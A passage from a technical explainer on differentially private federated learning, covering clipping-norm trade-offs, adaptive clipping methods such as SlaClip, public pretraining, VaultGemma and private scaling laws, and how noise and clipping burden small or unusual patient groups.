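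Auddy and colleagues analyse an extreme case, where every client trains almost to completion and the server averages the results once. Averaging reduces the local models' random errors but not a bias they share, which is larger when each client has fewer records. When the researchers divided 20,000 records among more and more clients, FedAvg's error grew fastest of the four methods compared. Their theory suggests that the bias becomes a problem when the number of clients exceeds about the square root of the total number of records, or roughly 140 clients for 20,000 records.

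Their method, FedNewton, adds one more round, in which each client corrects the averaged model using the curvature of its own loss. It comes close to the lower bound in two rounds, as long as the number of clients is well below N^(2/3), or about 740 here. For neural networks, they repeated the procedure several times and corrected only the last layer.

On CIFAR-10 at μ = 2, FedAvg and this repeated version did best when each of 100 clients had few images. FedSGD did best when clients had the most images, although it needs many more rounds. This fits the noise formula, because clients with more data can make more releases without losing too much accuracy.

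### Choosing the clipping norm

Clipping causes an error that remains even without noise. Suppose nine patients stayed in hospital for 4 days and one stayed for 14. The average is 5 days, and a model with a single parameter w should learn to predict it. At w = 5, each of the nine short stays has a gradient of +1 and the long stay has a gradient of −9, so they cancel. With C = 1, the long stay counts for only −1, and the average gradient is 0.8 instead of 0. Training therefore moves w down until the clipped gradients balance:

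9(w − 4) = 1, so w ≈ 4.11

With C = 3, the model settles at 4.33 days, and it reaches 5 only with C = 9. But C = 9 requires nine times as much noise as C = 1. Raising C therefore reduces the clipping error and increases the error from noise. With C = 1, more rounds only bring the model closer to 4.11, so they don't reduce the clipping error.

Vatan Khah, Chezhegov and colleagues (2026) prove in *Differentially Private Clipped-SGD* that private training with a fixed clipping threshold C converges only to a neighbourhood of the best model. Clipping does less harm far from that model. If the prediction were 30 days, all ten gradients would point the same way, and clipping would only shorten their average.

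Gaponov and colleagues split the average clipped gradient into a shortened copy of the true gradient and a remainder that can change its direction. The remainder depends on how much individual gradients differ. Some optimisers, such as Muon, ignore the gradient's overall length, so the shortening doesn't affect them. Switching to one is post-processing, so it doesn't increase the privacy loss.

The benefit is mixed in practice. On CIFAR-10, private Muon had the lowest average test loss at all but one batch size, though some of the differences were within the variation between runs. On language tasks, it was best only for small batches, and the older optimiser Adam did best near the best batch size for private training. None of the private Muon runs met the theorem's condition on the noise, so the theory can't explain these results yet.

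Another option is to change C during training as gradients shrink. A common method adjusts C, aiming to leave a chosen fraction of gradients, such as half, unclipped. *On the Convergence of DP-SGD with Adaptive Clipping* proves that this method has a bias much like that of a fixed C.

Choosing the clipping limit C also requires measuring the gradients' lengths, which depend on private data. *An Adaptive Gradient Clipping and Noise Injection Mechanism* (2026) sets C to the median gradient length in each round. Training converged in 1,135 rounds, compared with 1,218 for a fixed C and 1,041 without privacy. The 83-round reduction from a fixed C is an improvement at equal privacy only if the total privacy loss includes the loss from using the medians. Auddy and colleagues set C from the 90th percentile of the clients' gradient lengths in their simulations, and say they ignore the resulting privacy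 loss.

*SlaClip* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gets the information from the release itself. It attaches a few extra numbers to each gradient, using the room left when the gradient is shorter than the limit C. A gradient of length 0.6C, for example, can carry extra numbers with a combined length of up to 0.8C, since 0.6² + 0.8² = 1. With five extra numbers, a gradient about half as long as C fills two completely and one partly, and a longer gradient fills fewer.

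The server adds up the extended gradients and applies the usual noise. No contribution exceeds C, so the privacy guarantee is the same as for ordinary DP-SGD with the same σ. The extra totals give a noisy estimate of how many gradients are long and how many are short, which the server uses to adjust both C and the share of gradients it aims to clip. Adjusting the share prevents large numbers of tiny gradients late in training from pulling C down too far, as they can when the share is fixed.

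In tests at matched privacy budgets, SlaClip had the best or second-best accuracy in every setting and was less sensitive to the initial choice of C. That would improve the trade-off, and it should also save tuning runs, which add to the privacy loss. However, SlaClip weakens the protection of patients with short gradients in a way the official privacy figure doesn't show. These patients normally lose much less privacy than that figure, but the attached numbers lengthen their contributions and reduce the margin.

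### Starting from public data

Pretraining on public data causes no privacy loss and lets private training start closer to the best model. In the bowl example with 1,000 patients, suppose training starts at distance 0.1 from the best model instead of 1. With the same C, the best number of rounds falls from 28 to 6, and the lowest squared error falls from 0.017 to 0.005. Most of the accuracy comes from the public data, because pretraining has already brought the squared error down to 0.01 and private training only halves it.

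Training fewer parameters reduces the noise directly. If the hospitals train 1% of the parameters and freeze the rest, d falls by a factor of 100 and the noise vector becomes ten times shorter, as if they had ten times as many patients. The frozen part can't adapt to their data, so this works only if it learned something relevant from the public data. Hayes and colleagues combined the two methods to reach 89% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 10.

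The guarantee then covers only the private data. *VaultGemma* (2025), Google's report on a language model trained privately from the start, warns that a model may have memorised personal information from web text before private fine-tuning, which doesn't erase it. Calling such a model "private" can give people a false sense of security. In the June 2026 talk *Private Tuning of LLMs in Practice*, Sinha stated the narrower aim of protecting a particular fine-tuning dataset from extraction.

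### Private language models

The largest experiments on this trade-off use DP-SGD or a variant of it to train on text held centrally. Although they are not federated, they show how accuracy depends on the number of people whose data is used, the amount of computation and the amount of noise.

In *Scaling Laws for Differentially Private Language Models*, McKenna, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained BERT models with up to 778 million parameters at 18 noise levels. They then estimated the best combination of model size, batch size and number of steps for a given amount of data, computation and privacy. In their analysis, each person contributes one sequence of text.

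More computation keeps improving a language model trained without differential privacy, but with privacy the improvement nearly stops at some point. For 100 million people and ε = 1, that point is around 10²⁰ arithmetic operations, with a model of 114 million parameters. Further improvement requires data from more people or a larger ε.

At 10²² operations, the best model size is about 100 million parameters with privacy, compared with about 10 billion without it. A standard rule for ordinary training is 20 tokens (words or parts of words) per parameter, but McKenna and colleagues found that good ratios typically lie between 1,000 and 100,000 when ε is between 1 and 10. Even at ε = 1,000, which gives no meaningful protection against membership guesses, training behaved more like training at ε = 1 than like training without noise.

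They estimate that training a billion-parameter model optimally could require data from a billion people, 10²³ operations and a "generous" ε of about 10. This is an extrapolation, because their training runs used batches of 1,024 and they calculated the effect of larger batches from the noise level alone.

VaultGemma has a billion parameters and a stated ε of 2 at δ = 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰, because its privacy unit is a sequence of 1,024 tokens, which is much smaller than one person's data. A dataset of 13 trillion tokens contains over 12 billion such sequences. Some documents may appear up to seven times in the training data, and each copy counts separately. If a one-sequence document appears seven times, the simple group bound gives an ε of 14. Someone who wrote hundreds of web pages has much weaker protection still.

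Training took 100,000 steps of about 518,000 sequences each. If training used all 13 trillion tokens, each sequence took part only about four times on average. The noise multiplier was 0.61. Dividing it by the batch size and multiplying by the square root of a billion gives a noise length of about 0.04C in each averaged gradient, so the noise can be much shorter than C even for a model of this size. A federated project would struggle to match that batch size. Google's keyboard training used 6,500 devices per round, about an eightieth as many contributions.

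The table compares VaultGemma with two models trained without privacy. The first three rows are standard benchmarks. The last row, from *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026), gives the average share of factual claims that were correct when the models wrote about science.

| Test | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-E (easy science questions) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
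| HellaSwag (choosing a plausible continuation) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| TriviaQA (factual questions) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |
| Correct claims about science | 39.5 | 50.4 | 39.1 |

Google's researchers conclude that private training now produces models about as useful as non-private ones from roughly five years earlier. Privacy may not explain the whole gap between VaultGemma and Gemma 3, since VaultGemma used the older architecture and training recipe of Gemma 2. In return, the researchers found no memorised text when they prompted VaultGemma with the openings of about a million training samples, while every Gemma model trained without privacy had memorised some.

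### Accuracy in federated tests

Auddy and colleagues ran far smaller federated tests. They divided 70,000 handwritten digits among 80 clients, with at least 800 images each, and trained logistic regressions at μ = 6 and μ = 2. Accuracy was nearly the same at both settings and close to that of federated training without noise.

This is encouraging for hospitals with plenty of data and a simple model, but it shows little about strict guarantees, since both values of μ are loose. The task is also easy. With neural networks at μ = 2, every method became less accurate as the same images were divided among more clients, from 100 up to 1,000.

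### Who pays for the noise

Average accuracy can hide large differences between patients. In the hospital-stay example, clipping at C = 1 lowered the prediction from 5 days to 4.11. The error fell from 1 day to 0.11 for the nine typical patients, but rose from 9 days to 9.89 for the patient who stayed 14 days. Clipping protects unusual patients by limiting their influence on the model, so the model also learns less from them.

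An adaptive C can make this worse. As the model gets better at predicting the majority, most gradients shrink, and C shrinks with them. Patients whom the model still predicts badly have long gradients, which are clipped more and more as C falls. *Mitigating Disparate Impact of Differentially Private Learning through Bounded Adaptive Clipping* (Zhao, Rehn and colleagues, 2026) sets a minimum for C, which improved accuracy for minority groups. The minimum keeps the noise higher late in training, so it may reduce accuracy for the majority.

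Noise also affects small groups more, even without clipping. Suppose 1,000 of 100,000 patients have a rare condition, and some pattern occurs only among them. Their gradients can contribute at most 0.01C to the average. If a total of ρ = 0.5 is split across 100 rounds, a 10,000-parameter model has noise of length 0.01C in each average, the same as the group's largest possible signal. For patterns specific to the group, the hospitals are in effect training on only 1,000 patients. This may be why VaultGemma lost so much on TriviaQA, since many trivia facts appear in only a few documents.

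When each client adds its own noise, small clients have a further disadvantage. If we ignore the constants and logarithms in the lower bound and set μ = 0.5 and d = 100, a hospital with 1,000 patients counts in full. A clinic with 100 patients counts as if it had 25, and one with 10 patients counts as if it had a quarter of a patient. A hundred of these 10-patient clinics together hold as many records as the hospital but contribute about as much information as 25 patients.

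When noise is the main source of error, the most accurate way to combine the clients gives small ones even less weight. Auddy and colleagues' best weights are proportional to nᵢ² instead of nᵢ, so a hospital with ten times as many patients as a clinic gets a hundred times the weight. This is harmless if all clients' records come from the same distribution, as they assume. But if the clinics are rural and the hospital is in a city, the model will mostly fit the city's patients.

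Secure aggregation would help the clinics because they could share one draw of noise instead of each adding a full one. It wouldn't help a group that is small across the whole project. It is also hard to find out that the model works badly for such a group. If a clinic counts the model's mistakes among its 20 patients with a rare disease and publishes the total with noise of standard deviation 10, readers will learn almost nothing about how well the model works for those patients.
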